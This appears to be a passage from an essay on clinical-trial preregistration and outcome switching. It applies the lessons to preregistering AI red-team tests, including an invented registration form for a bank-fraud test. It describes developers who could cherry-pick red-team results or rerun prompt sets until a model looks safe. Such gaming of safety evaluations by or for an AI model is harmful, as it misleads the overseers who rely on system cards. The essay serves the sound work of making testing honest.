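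### What editors and trialists answered

In 2015, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues at Oxford decided to correct outcome switching as well as count it. For six weeks, they checked all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals (*COMPare*, 2019). They compared each paper with the protocol (the full trial plan) if a version from before the trial was public, and otherwise with the trial's registry entry. They judged the papers by CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that 585 journals endorse. Under CONSORT, researchers may change outcomes if they declare and explain the changes in the paper, so they counted declared changes as correct reporting.

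Of the 67 papers, 58 (87%) broke the guidelines. That rate is much higher than the usual one in three because a single missing secondary outcome counted as a violation. Only 13 trials (19%) left out a primary outcome. The papers also contained an average of 5.4 new outcomes each that were not labeled as new.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 papers, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days, while the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* posted all seven of theirs online. Only one paper, in the *BMJ*, got a formal correction to its outcomes.

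The editors at *Annals* gave the most considered defence. They wrote that registered outcomes sometimes turn out to be wrong, and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". That is true, but CONSORT already allows for such cases. They also preferred protocols to registry entries, which they thought were often vague or out of date. This would be a good argument if readers could see the protocols, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial. When Goldacre and colleagues asked for a protocol that one paper described as available on request, the drug company Gilead told them it was confidential.

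Other editors mostly argued that the problem was someone else's responsibility. *JAMA* considered inaccurate registry entries a matter for the people who run the registries. *NEJM* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that it lacked the space to print every outcome, and that interested readers could compare the paper with the registration. Goldacre and colleagues had found that this comparison took one to seven hours per trial. The lack of space is also hard to reconcile with the many new outcomes that the journals printed.

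NEJM's editors also sent journalists a list of six supposed errors in the assessment of one hepatitis trial. Goldacre and colleagues say all six objections were mistaken. In one, the editors pointed to a result from the fourth week of treatment, but the missing outcome was a measurement four weeks after treatment ended. If editors at a leading journal can make that mistake with the documents in front of them, ordinary readers are unlikely to do better.

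The researchers behind 20 of the trials replied publicly, and Goldacre and colleagues analysed their replies in a companion paper, also titled *COMPare* (2019). Some of the researchers had good scientific reasons for their changes. One team had registered length of hospital stay as an outcome, then reported survivors' stays and days to death separately. Patients who die early have short stays, so the combined figure could make a deadlier treatment look better. The change was sensible, but the team hadn't mentioned it in its own paper.

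A team that had tested blood pressure drugs argued that it had fixed its outcomes before "unblinding", when researchers learn which patients got which treatment. Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT requires researchers to declare any change made after the trial starts. They are right about the rule. But I would not dismiss the team's argument, because researchers who don't know who got the drug can't easily pick the outcomes that favour it.

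 Red teams have no equivalent protection, since testers read the model's responses as they come in.

Other replies were weaker. One team blamed the word limit for not fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, but its paper reported 16 outcomes that it had never registered. Another objected that Goldacre and colleagues inflated their totals by counting each time point as a separate outcome. This does raise the average number of new outcomes, which was 5.4, but a company that can choose between time points can report week six instead of week twelve.

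Only eight teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Three teams said their mistake was not updating the registry afterwards to match the paper, an update that would have made the switch harder to see.

Goldacre and colleagues took part in the dispute they describe, so their judgments of the replies deserve some caution. But they published their assessment of every outcome during the dispute, and they know of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies they reported.

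### What the counts can't show

An undeclared change is not necessarily biased. Researchers may switch to a better questionnaire, or shorten the follow-up because patients are dropping out, and then forget to mention it. Prieto and colleagues point out that how much a discrepancy matters depends on when and why the researchers made the change, and how it relates to the results. Outsiders can often find out when a change appeared in the registry, but rarely what the researchers knew at the time. The one-in-three figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many trials are biased.

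Checking papers against registry entries also misses many changes, because the entries are often vague. A company that registers only "pain", with no scale or time of measurement, gets credit for registering but can choose both later without anyone detecting a switch. Chen and colleagues had to exclude 74 of the 559 trials they checked because the registered primary outcome was missing or unclear. In *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* (2023), only 44% of the primary outcomes in registry entries included both a method and a time of measurement.

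Late registration hides earlier changes. Researchers who register after a trial has ended can copy the outcomes they intend to publish, so the entry will match the paper. Chen and colleagues excluded another 92 trials for this reason. Kapp and colleagues examined 251 COVID-19 trials and found that researchers had registered 94 of them after the trial began. The count also omits unregistered and unpublished trials, and there is little reason to think that researchers ran either group more carefully than the rest.

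Even a timely entry can mislead readers who look only at its current version. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, traced the full registry histories of 1,746 trials at German university medical centres and compared a random sample of 292 with the published papers. In 41 of the 292 (14%), the paper matched the latest entry, but the researchers had changed a primary outcome after the trial started. In total, 161 trials (55%) had at least one change, including minor ones, at some stage, and only two of those 161 papers reported it. The assessors often disagreed at first about whether a paper matched its entry, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but it is clear that almost none of the papers disclosed the changes.

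### Detecting a switch and preventing one

A registry makes outcome switching detectable. Without one, Goldacre and colleagues could not have documented switches in their letters, and nobody could have counted them in the other studies. If a developer ran a fraud test and left it out of its system card, a registry of red-team plans could make the omission detectable too, because the plan would remain on record without a reported result.

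Preventing outcome switching requires somebody to compare the paper with the registered plan and refuse to publish until the researchers fix or explain the differences. Journals were in the best position to do this, but most of them didn't. Showing peer reviewers the plan is not enough. The 2023 review mentions a trial that gave medical journals' peer reviewers information about each study's registration and found no reduction in discrepancies.

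## Whether registration reduced bias

Registries let outsiders catch researchers who switch outcomes, but it is harder to tell whether they made published results more trustworthy. The best test would be to randomly assign trials to be registered or not, which nobody has done. Researchers have instead compared trials from before and after registration rules changed, or trials registered on time with trials registered late or not at all. These groups always differ in other ways too. The findings are mixed, partly because "registered" can mean anything from a detailed plan filed in advance to a vague entry filed after the trial ended.

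### Heart trials before and after 2000

In heart research, Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing the results.

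Kaplan and Irvin suggest that researchers used to measure many things and present the most successful one as the main result, and that registration made this harder. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to present that measure as their main result, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have looked successful, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That is close to the earlier rate of 57%, but it assumes that every team would have switched measures.

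Kaplan and Irvin also checked several other explanations. Comparing treatments with effective drugs instead of placebos makes a benefit harder to show, but the share of trials using placebos barely changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after). Industry was involved in 23 of the 25 later trials, which would normally make positive results more likely. Unpublished failures probably don't explain the change either, because researchers publish most trials of this size.

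Other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary heart care improved, so new treatments had less room to help. The NHLBI also became much more involved in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change.

The dates in the paper's tables make registration an even weaker explanation. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded in the 1990s, so their teams could have registered only after work had begun. Only one of those 18 trials found a benefit. Registering partway through may have stopped some teams from switching outcomes at the end. But the full decline in positive results appears even among trials that nobody could have registered at the start, so something else probably caused much of it.

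### When the drug's maker pays

Drug companies often pay for trials of their own products, much as AI developers run most of the tests on their own models. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) measured how sponsorship affects results by looking at trials that compared the same drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

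Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, Oostrom found that a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker had sponsored the trial or had some other financial tie to it. Oostrom also found that companies fund trials of better drugs and test them against weaker competitors, but neither practice can explain the difference, because the comparison was between trials of the same pair of drugs.

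Most of this sponsorship effect seems to come from selective publication. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, while the result made little difference to whether other trials were published. Differences in dosage, trial length and patient characteristics explained almost none of the effect, though sponsors could have influenced the design in ways that Oostrom couldn't observe.

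If the problem is trials that companies leave unpublished, registration should help, because it puts those trials on record. The sponsorship effect shrank after leading journals began to require registration in 2005. Sponsorship added 0.22 standard deviations to a drug's measured advantage in trials published up to then and about 0.07 in later trials, a fall of roughly 70%. Oostrom also found an effect of 0.19 in unregistered trials and about zero in registered ones. This comparison is much less certain, because only about 12% of the sample was registered and the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

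The main weakness is that much else changed at the same time. Congress passed its law on reporting results in 2007, and the effect kept falling afterwards. Attitudes to transparency were also changing. Comparing registered with unregistered trials doesn't solve this, because the registered ones came about ten years later on average. Oostrom also counted a trial as registered if it had a ClinicalTrials.gov number, which researchers get even if they register late.

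Her results are good evidence that the reforms as a whole reduced sponsors' influence, but weaker evidence that registration alone did. They are still encouraging for AI, because a developer that leaves an unfavorable test result out of its system card is doing much the same thing as a company that leaves an unfavorable trial unpublished.

### Results just over the line

Another approach is to look for signs of manipulation in the results themselves. Medical researchers usually report a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as theirs if the treatment did nothing. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. A drug with a p-value of 4.9% may therefore count as a success and one with a p-value of 5.1% as a failure, although the evidence for them is practically the same.

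If researchers don't manipulate or selectively report results, p-values just below 5% should be about as common as p-values just above it. A sudden jump in the number of results just below 5% suggests that researchers with near misses either reanalysed the data until they crossed the threshold (p-hacking) or didn't report the results. The test can't distinguish p-hacking from non-reporting.

Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, applied this test to 4,810 drug trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers had registered 3,604 of the trials by their start date and the other 1,206 later. The trials registered late had a clear jump at the significance threshold, with results about 54% more common just on the significant side than just on the other side. Those registered on time had no significant jump. Neither group had one for secondary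 outcomes, which fits the theory, since a company has less to gain from manipulating those.

But teams that register on time are also more careful in other ways. For example, their trials were more likely to have an independent committee monitoring the data and to conceal from patients which treatment they were getting. So Decker and Ottaviani compared the two groups' results near the significance threshold while adjusting for such differences. Before adjustment, 63% of these results were significant in the late group, compared with about 55% in the on-time group. Adjusting barely changed the gap.

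They then added sponsor fixed effects, which means comparing trials only with other trials by the same sponsor. Suppose one company is honest and always registers on time, while another is dishonest and always registers late. Comparing the two would make registration look effective even if it did nothing. Comparing each company's early registrations with its own late ones removes that problem. With every adjustment included, the gap grew to 12 percentage points, though the estimate was less certain.

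This still doesn't settle whether registration caused the difference. A large company or university runs many trials with different teams, and a well-organised team may both register on time and report honestly. Decker and Ottaviani wanted to compare trials by the same researchers, but the registry has too little information about who they were. A sponsor can also change its habits. If it became stricter about everything in 2010, its later trials would be both better registered and better reported. Adjusting for a trial's start year only removes changes that all sponsors shared.

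The same-sponsor result also depends on how close to the line a result has to be to count. The 12-point gap comes from a window of 0.2 standard errors on either side of the line. With a window of 0.1, the gap is about 5 points in the other direction, and with a window of 0.3 it is only 2 points. The narrowest window contains few results, so its gap could easily be a fluke, and Decker and Ottaviani had good reasons to prefer 0.2. But the same-sponsor comparison, which comes closest to showing causation, is still the least stable, and much less stable than the comparison without sponsor effects.

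The sample is also selective, because only 9.5% of the eligible trials reported a precise p-value for a primary outcome. Decker and Ottaviani think these were probably the better trials, so manipulation may be more common in the rest.

A smooth curve also doesn't prove that the results are honest. The test detects near misses that somebody hid or pushed over the significance threshold. A researcher who replaces a clearly nonsignificant outcome with a highly significant one leaves no trace near the threshold. That may partly explain why the curve for promptly registered trials looks smooth even though about a third of published trials have a discrepancy in their primary outcome. Another possible reason is that Decker and Ottaviani used results from the registry, which may follow the registered outcomes more closely than journal papers do.

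An earlier study of the same registry shows that incentives also matter. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, found no cluster of results just past the threshold for statistical significance in the registry as a whole. They did find a jump at the threshold in phase III trials, the large final tests before a drug's approval, but it was statistically significant only for small companies, which may depend on one drug and have less reputation to lose.

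Adda and colleagues also show that a rise in significant results need not come from selective reporting. In industry-sponsored trials, the share of significant results rose from 46% in phase II to 71% in phase III. For the ten largest companies, the sensible practice of dropping drugs that do poorly in phase II explained nearly the whole rise.

### Comparisons that found little or nothing

The simplest method is to compare how often registered and unregistered trials report positive results. The Publication Plan's *Trial registration may be associated with reduced publication bias* (2015) summarises one comparison in which 70% of unregistered trials and 52% of registered trials did so. The editor Joseph Ross described the difference as "suggesting, but not proving" that registration helps. This caution was justified, since other similar comparisons have found little or no difference.

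In a 2014 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the political scientist Macartan Humphreys called the case for registration a good argument but wrote that "there is no evidence that registration really works". He and his colleagues Albert Fang and Grant Gordon planned to study the journals' registration requirement by comparing medical publications from before and after it. They offered $200 for the best guess at the answer, according to *Does trial registration make an impact on publication bias?*, a post by the research transparency group BITSS.

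Decker and Ottaviani report that Fang, Gordon and Humphreys (2015) found no evidence that the registration requirement affected publication bias. The distribution of p-values near the significance threshold did not noticeably change.

Like other before-and-after studies, the working paper by Fang and colleagues can't separate the rule's effect from that of other changes, though here those changes could have hidden a benefit instead of creating a false one. The paper examined what happened across medical publishing when journals adopted the rule, which many researchers followed late, vaguely or not at all. Decker and Ottaviani instead separated trials registered on time from those registered late. Timely registration could therefore reduce bias even if the rule achieved little.

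The American Economic Association's registry for economists, opened in 2013, shows how little registration can involve, since it accepts entries even after an experiment has ended. Abrams, Libgober and List (2020), in *Research Registries*, found that economists failed to register more than 90% of their randomised experiments. They registered only half of the rest before the experiment began.

The entries were also vague. Abrams and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen preregistrations and found that even the most precise outcomes lacked either an exact definition or a time of measurement. They compared a typical good entry to "number of fruits each experimental subject consumes", which lets the researcher choose which fruit to count and in which month. They found working papers for 119 of the 300. Researchers had changed how they constructed a primary outcome in 10% of cases and added a new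 one in 25%.

They repeated the analysis with 300 early entries from ClinicalTrials.gov. Those were somewhat more precise, but the resulting papers followed them about equally well. In a 2023 version of the work, which Decker and Ottaviani cite, Abrams and colleagues found no sign that registering with the economists' registry reduced p-hacking. This is unsurprising, given how little these registrations commit researchers to.

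### Detailed plans and bare registrations

Economics offers a way to separate the effect of registering a study from the effect of planning its analysis. Researchers who use the American Economic Association's registry can choose whether to attach a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses they will test and how. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) compared registrations with and without a plan. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomised experiments, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of the experiments and attached a plan to 44 of those.

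Registration alone made no visible difference. Near the 5% line, results from registered experiments were only two percentage points less likely to be significant than results from unregistered ones, which could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one if the experiment was registered, and 1.67 times as likely if it wasn't.

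Detailed plans seemed to matter more than registration alone. Among registered experiments, results near the significance threshold were about ten percentage points less likely to be significant if the researchers had attached a plan. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely without one.

These findings are the best evidence that the content of a registration matters, but they have several problems:

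- Experiments with a plan did better than registered experiments without one, but no better than unregistered experiments. If plans prevent p-hacking, they should beat both. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that different kinds of researcher choose to register, which could explain the pattern but also makes the comparison less reliable.
- The difference appeared at the 5% line and not at the 10% line, which economists also use.
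- They counted an experiment as registered if its authors had filed before it ended. Under a stricter rule that required filing before the start, only 29 papers would have qualified. Some of the "registered" researchers could have seen data first.
- They hadn't included the comparison of plans in their own preregistration, and they say that readers should treat it as exploratory.

They also looked at what the registrations contained. Some listed an outcome as broad as "health outcomes" instead of something specific, such as the number of cardiac arrests. About a third of the estimates in the registered papers concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention, and eight papers reported none of their registered outcomes. Surprisingly, precise registrations weren't clearly associated with less p-hacking. This counts against the idea that detail is what matters, although a registration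 can describe outcomes precisely and still leave open how to analyze them.

Bare registration might do more in medicine than in economics, plausibly because it leaves medical researchers fewer choices. The drug trials in Decker and Ottaviani's sample reported about two p-values each for their primary outcomes, so naming the outcome removes much of the researcher's freedom. The economics papers contained an average of 51 test results, so a one-line entry restricts very little. Red teaming looks more like the economics case, because testers also have many choices.

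### Registered reports and a retraction in psychology

Psychology has gone further than either field. In a registered report, researchers send a journal their question and methods before they collect any data. Reviewers criticise the plan, and the journal decides whether to accept the study before anybody knows the result. The researchers have little reason to hunt for a significant finding, because the journal has promised to publish the study whether or not they find one.

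Registered reports have a large effect on what gets published. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of this gap probably comes from the choice of topics, since researchers may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt, including attempts to replicate other people's findings. But psychologists are unlikely to guess right 96% of the time, so much of the gap probably comes from removing bias.

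Registered reports combine a detailed plan written in advance, critical review of that plan, and publication of the results whatever they are. Ordinary registration doesn't bring these features together. The combination makes registered reports the most promising model, but it also means that their success is weak evidence of what registration would achieve without the other features.

Without such checks, psychologists often leave out parts of their studies. An American programme called Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences runs survey experiments for researchers and keeps the questionnaires, so outsiders can compare what each study measured with what its paper reported. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis of these papers by Franco and colleagues, which found that about 40% of the studies failed to report all the experimental conditions and about 70% failed to report all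 the outcomes in the questionnaire.

Even experts on preregistration can get this wrong. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 16 new findings from four psychology laboratories replicated at a high rate, and credited rigorous practices, including preregistration. Several of the researchers were prominent advocates of these reforms.

The researchers said in the paper that they had preregistered its analyses. Critics checked the project's records and found that the plans on file didn't cover the main analysis of how well the findings replicated. The journal investigated and retracted the paper in September 2024. The researchers accepted that their statements about preregistration were wrong, but disputed the journal's other criticisms, including that they had chosen outcomes and analyses after seeing data.

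The retraction shows that a claim of preregistration needs checking, and that peer reviewers and editors may accept it without reading the plan. It doesn't show that preregistration fails or that the 16 findings were false. An AI developer could make the same mistake as the paper in good faith, by registering individual tests and then basing its headline safety claim on a summary that nobody had planned.

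### Early, specific, complete and checked

The evidence modestly supports registration in general and more strongly supports a strict version. Four features stand out, though no study has varied all of them separately.

Most of the suspicious jump in Decker and Ottaviani's late group came from trials registered more than a tenth of the way through, while trials registered slightly late looked less worrying. The same tolerance would be too generous for AI, because a tenth of a three-week evaluation is about two days, and an automated attacker can produce thousands of results in that time. A developer would have to file its plan before the first scored attempt.

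The registration should also be specific. The evidence for this is weaker because it relies heavily on the economics papers and their awkward comparison with unregistered experiments. But vague entries are a problem regardless of those statistics. A developer that registered only "cybersecurity testing" would still be free to choose which results to report, as would a drug company that registered only "pain" as its outcome.

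Completeness means that the developer reports something for every registered test. Oostrom's results support this most directly, because the sponsorship effect came mainly from missing trials. They also show that reporting in medicine is still far from complete. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in her data, even though she searched exhaustively for published and unpublished trials.

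Finally, somebody has to check whether registered results are reported. This is the only feature with evidence from a randomised experiment, although the experiment tested ways to get results reported, not registration itself. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) searched for results on hypotheses in the economists' registry eight or nine years after registration and found none available for 58% of them. Of the available results, 64% were null, so researchers were willing to publish many null results.

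Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues then randomly divided the studies into four groups. They left one group alone and emailed authors in the second a blank form, encouraging them to report. Authors in the third group got a form already filled in with each registered hypothesis and the closest published result or, if there wasn't one, a request to explain why. The fourth group got the same form and an offer of 30 hours of research help or $1,500.

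The blank form didn't increase the share of hypotheses with results. The completed form raised it by about six percentage points, and the offer of help added nothing. Authors who received the completed form also explained more of the missing results, often by saying they had never run the experiment or had no data. So reporting improves when an outsider does the comparison first and asks about specific omissions, but about half of the hypotheses still had no result. A developer under a voluntary scheme would be as free to ignore the request as these authors were.

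## What a red-team registration would contain and how it would be kept

A developer that wants to preregister its red-team tests can choose from several templates for planning or reporting AI tests, but none was written mainly for red teaming. The templates cover most of the fields a registration needs. Their designers have said much less about who should keep the record and what to do with a plan that is too dangerous to publish.

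### Existing templates

The most complete template is *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for evaluating any kind of AI. It divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of planning (step 3.2), evaluators file their plan in a time-stamped repository, leaving out sensitive details. In the last step (6.4), they add the final report and explain any departures from the plan. Evaluators may make the registration public or share it only with trusted readers, such as a review board.

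Carro and colleagues include red teaming in the protocol, but they want every evaluation to produce an estimate. A red team would therefore try to estimate how likely and how serious a model's failures are, instead of finding as many as possible. That aim is reasonable for a test that will be cited in a system card as evidence of safety, but less suitable for a red team whose job is to find flaws for engineers to fix. The researchers also admit that the protocol is a poor fit for very short timelines and purely exploratory work. A lot of testing before release falls into one of those categories. One of their worked examples is a red-team study of GPT-3, but the study was already finished when they filled in the form. They defer the question of who would run a repository.

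Vaccaro designed a template for behavioural experiments on AI agents that covers settings in more detail. Researchers record the exact model version, the settings that control how random its output is, limits on length and retries, and the full text of every prompt. If another AI model grades the responses, they register its version and instructions too. They also confirm that they haven't started collecting data.

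The most useful field for red teaming covers pilot work. Researchers state how many prompt versions they tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the plan. Without this field, a developer could try fifteen sets of prompts, register the set that produced the fewest harmful responses, and present the rerun as a new test. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about their pilots, but argues that a record makes lying riskier.

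Red teamers can't register their prompts word for word if they write each one in reply to the model's last answer. They can register a procedure instead. Vaccaro allows staged plans, in which researchers set the rule for the next step in advance. In her example, if a model gets less than 20% of the pilot questions right, the researchers give it 500 more tokens of context (a token is roughly a piece of a word). But she had in mind experiments where nobody attacks the model, so a red-team version would need extra fields for the attackers and the safeguards.

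*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, written after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, AI companies and elsewhere. A developer that follows it states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, which safeguards were on, how many times it ran the test and how often the graders agreed. The developer should also say what findings would have falsified its conclusions and whether it registered them in advance. A developer that didn't register them could apparently satisfy this item by saying so, because the standard only governs reporting. The standard also doesn't cover red teaming, although McCaslin and colleagues think that many of the same considerations apply. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another reporting checklist, has a stricter item on whether the designers of an evaluation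 made a publicly verifiable, time-stamped plan before they built it.

A rare account of preregistration in practice comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). The institute, a government body, tests models from the leading companies, often just before release. Its staff design the experiments and draft the report before they start setting up the model for testing, and senior staff and outside advisers review the drafts. The plan has four parts:

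- the background, including the risk in question
- the methods, including the tasks, scoring and analysis
- the rules for "elicitation", meaning the work of getting the model to perform at its best
- the general form of the results, including the headline statements the staff expect to make.

The institute puts "preregistration" in quotation marks, which seems right. Its stated aims are to agree on what the report will look like, save work during the test and leave time for quality checks. It doesn't mention selective reporting or an outside registry, so a reader couldn't use the plan to check the published results. The plan also omits the final prompts and settings, because staff adjust them once they have the model. But the institute's practice shows that a short timeline doesn't rule out a plan, because evaluators can write one for a three-week test before the model arrives.

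RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), by Paskov and colleagues, covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) and is partly for companies that must meet the European Union's testing rules. Carro and colleagues report that it recommends preregistration as a gold standard but, like STREAM and the UK institute, gives little detail on how to do it.

### A registration for a fraud test

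In the invented entry below, a developer wants to know whether its chat product would help an amateur run a common kind of bank fraud. Each campaign is one tester's whole effort on one scenario and may include dozens of attempts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | An amateur scammer uses the chat product to pose as a victim's bank and persuade the victim to transfer money. |
| Model version and safeguards | Release candidate 3 (exact identifier attached), with the public product's standing instructions and filters. A separate entry covers the same model with the filters off. |
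| Tester skill and access | Twelve people with no background in fraud or computer security, and four former bank-fraud investigators. All use ordinary paid accounts. |
| Tools | Web search and one other AI model, named in the attachment. A campaign counts as harmful even if the other model supplied part of the answer. |
| Effort | Each tester runs one campaign on each of five scenarios, for up to two hours per campaign. This makes 80 campaigns. |
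| Grading | Two investigators who took no part in the testing grade every transcript using the attached instructions. A third settles disagreements. Anyone who rereads the transcripts marked harmful also rereads a random fifth of those marked harmless. |
| Exclusions | The developer drops a campaign only if an outage interrupts it, and then reruns it. Refusals count as harmless and stay in the total. |
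| Success criterion | The highest number of harmful campaigns that counts as a pass. |
| Stopping rule | The condition that ends testing, including what testers do after an early harmful result. |
| Pilot work already done | Three employees ran 14 campaigns on release candidate 2, and two were harmful. The developer then dropped a sixth scenario and rewrote the grading instructions twice. |
| Planned reporting | The system card gives the numbers of harmful, harmless and dropped campaigns for each scenario and each group of testers, whatever they turn out to be. |
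| Decision | Whether to release the model with its current fraud filter. After a fail, the developer changes the filter and files a new entry. |

A real entry would give a number for the success criterion and a specific condition for the stopping rule, and choosing both takes some statistics.

Several of the other fields settle disputes that have already come up over real tests. The "tools" field specifies beforehand how to count cases like the four Fable 5.1 exploits that relied on a second model. The rule on rereading prevents a one-sided review, and the rule on refusals stops the developer from later choosing between two very different scores.

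Outsiders can learn from the pilot field that the sixth scenario existed, and can ask why the developer dropped it. If both harmful campaigns came from that scenario, the developer may have dropped the one on which its model did worst. It may also have had a good reason, such as that no real scammer would try the scenario.

The form needs small changes for other kinds of test. For automated red teaming, the developer would describe the attacking model and its instructions instead of the testers' skills, and would enter the number of runs and the limit on calls to the target model in the effort field. For an expert panel, the developer would attach the grading scale and say how it will summarize the scores, for example by reporting every expert's score as well as the median.

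Economists disagree about how long a registration should be. *In Praise of Moderation* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers can usually get the key benefits of a long analysis plan by filling in the short fields of their profession's registry. The later evidence from Brodeur and colleagues is less encouraging about short entries. For red teaming, a sensible compromise is a one-page form with the scenarios and grading instructions attached. Most readers will want only the form, but the grading instructions can change a result as much as anything on it.

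### Dates and versions

A registry has to date each plan by its own clock, because a time stamp is useful only if the developer can't set it. Carro and colleagues would let evaluators file their plan in a version-control system, such as GitHub, that saves successive drafts. This is fine for a team's own records, but Git, the program GitHub is built on, takes the date of each saved draft from the user's computer, so anyone can backdate one.

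A genuine time stamp shows that a plan existed by a certain date, but not whether testing had already begun. For an outside evaluator, the date on which the developer first gave it access is largely enough to establish that. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, so a plan dated October 25 would have come before its tests. But a developer's own staff can use a model from the day it exists, so readers depend on a signed statement like the one in Vaccaro's template, or on computer logs that somebody outside the company can inspect.

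The registry also has to keep every version of the plan. On the AEA RCT Registry, which economists use, anyone can open a page that lists the time of each update and the contents of each changed field before and after. One such page shows that researchers made a hidden analysis plan public on December 4, 2024, a day after their previous update. A red-team registry could also show the first version next to the latest by default, so that readers don't mistake an altered plan for the original.

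### Amendments before and after results

Some changes are unavoidable, and a good amendment gives the details of each change and the reason for it. Because red teamers see responses as they arrive, it should also include how many results the developer had seen by the time of the change and how many of those were harmful.

An amendment filed before the first scored attempt does little harm, and the new plan can replace the old one. After that, the harm depends on what the developer changes. Suppose that 30 campaigns into the fraud test, a bank closes the website that one scenario relies on. The developer can replace the scenario and still report the campaigns it ran on the old one. Suppose instead that graders mark three of the first 30 campaigns as harmful, and the developer decides that its definition of "harmful" was too broad. The developer may be right, but readers have good reason to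 be suspicious. The graders should then apply both definitions to all 80 transcripts, and the system card should give both totals. This is much easier than in medicine, because graders can return to a stored transcript at any time, while doctors can't go back and measure a patient's pain in week twelve.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide that government AI institutes wrote for outside evaluators. Evaluators who refine a test as they go should record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. The guide does not cover red teaming, but this advice applies to any kind of test.

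A registration can have many amendments. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how people rank AI models, logged 147, kept a verification record for each, and disclosed those that affected a hypothesis at the point where they mattered. Few readers of a system card would work through 147 changes. A registry should therefore separate corrections of typing errors from changes to the grading, exclusions, success criterion or stopping rule, and the system card should mention every change of the second kind.

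The timing of pilot work affects how much of this appears on the record. Carro and colleagues put pilots after registration, so that anything the evaluators learn from them leads to a documented change. Vaccaro expects researchers to run pilots first and summarize them in the registration. Registering first is better where there is time for it, because the registry then holds the plan as it stood before anyone saw a model's response, and readers don't have to trust the developer's summary of a pilot that left no other record.

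### When the model changes during testing

Red teaming is meant to let developers find a failure, fix the model and test it again, and a registry shouldn't discourage that. But each retest is another chance for the model to pass by luck, and readers can allow for this only if they know how many rounds of testing there were.

The simplest rule is to record every result under the version that produced it. If the developer changes the model, its standing instructions or its filters, it files a new entry linked to the old one, and the old result stays on the record. The system card might then report that testers got harmful help from candidate 3 in five of 80 campaigns and from candidate 4 in none. Reporting both results is more informative than reporting only the second, and the developer gets credit for the fix.

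*Gubernaut* (2026), a test of control software for AI agents, is a small example of this approach. The researchers fixed their pass and fail criteria on June 10, 2026, and looked at the results the next day. They then wanted to add a fourth model, Grok 4.3, which could have looked like adding models until enough passed. They registered the addition separately on June 20 and left the earlier results untouched under their own time stamp. The dates also show that registration needn't slow a fast project.

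Developers can't repeat every test after every small change, especially one that needs an expert panel. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and are similar to the one the company will release. It says that nobody yet knows how to define "similar" precisely. Until somebody does, the developer should state in its plan which later changes would leave the result valid, because if it decides after a good result, it will be tempted to call every change minor. In the fraud example, the plan might say that a change to the model's tone doesn't require a new test but any change to the fraud filter does.

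Evaluators can also register a plan for models that don't exist yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the researchers tested their method on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered it for future mid-range chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with rules on which releases would qualify. They used the first qualifying release, xAI's Grok 4.20, for the confirmatory test and treated five later models as exploratory follow-ups.

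A developer could likewise register its fraud test for every release candidate after a certain date. It would have to include all of them because, unlike the researchers, a developer chooses which model comes next and may already have tried it.

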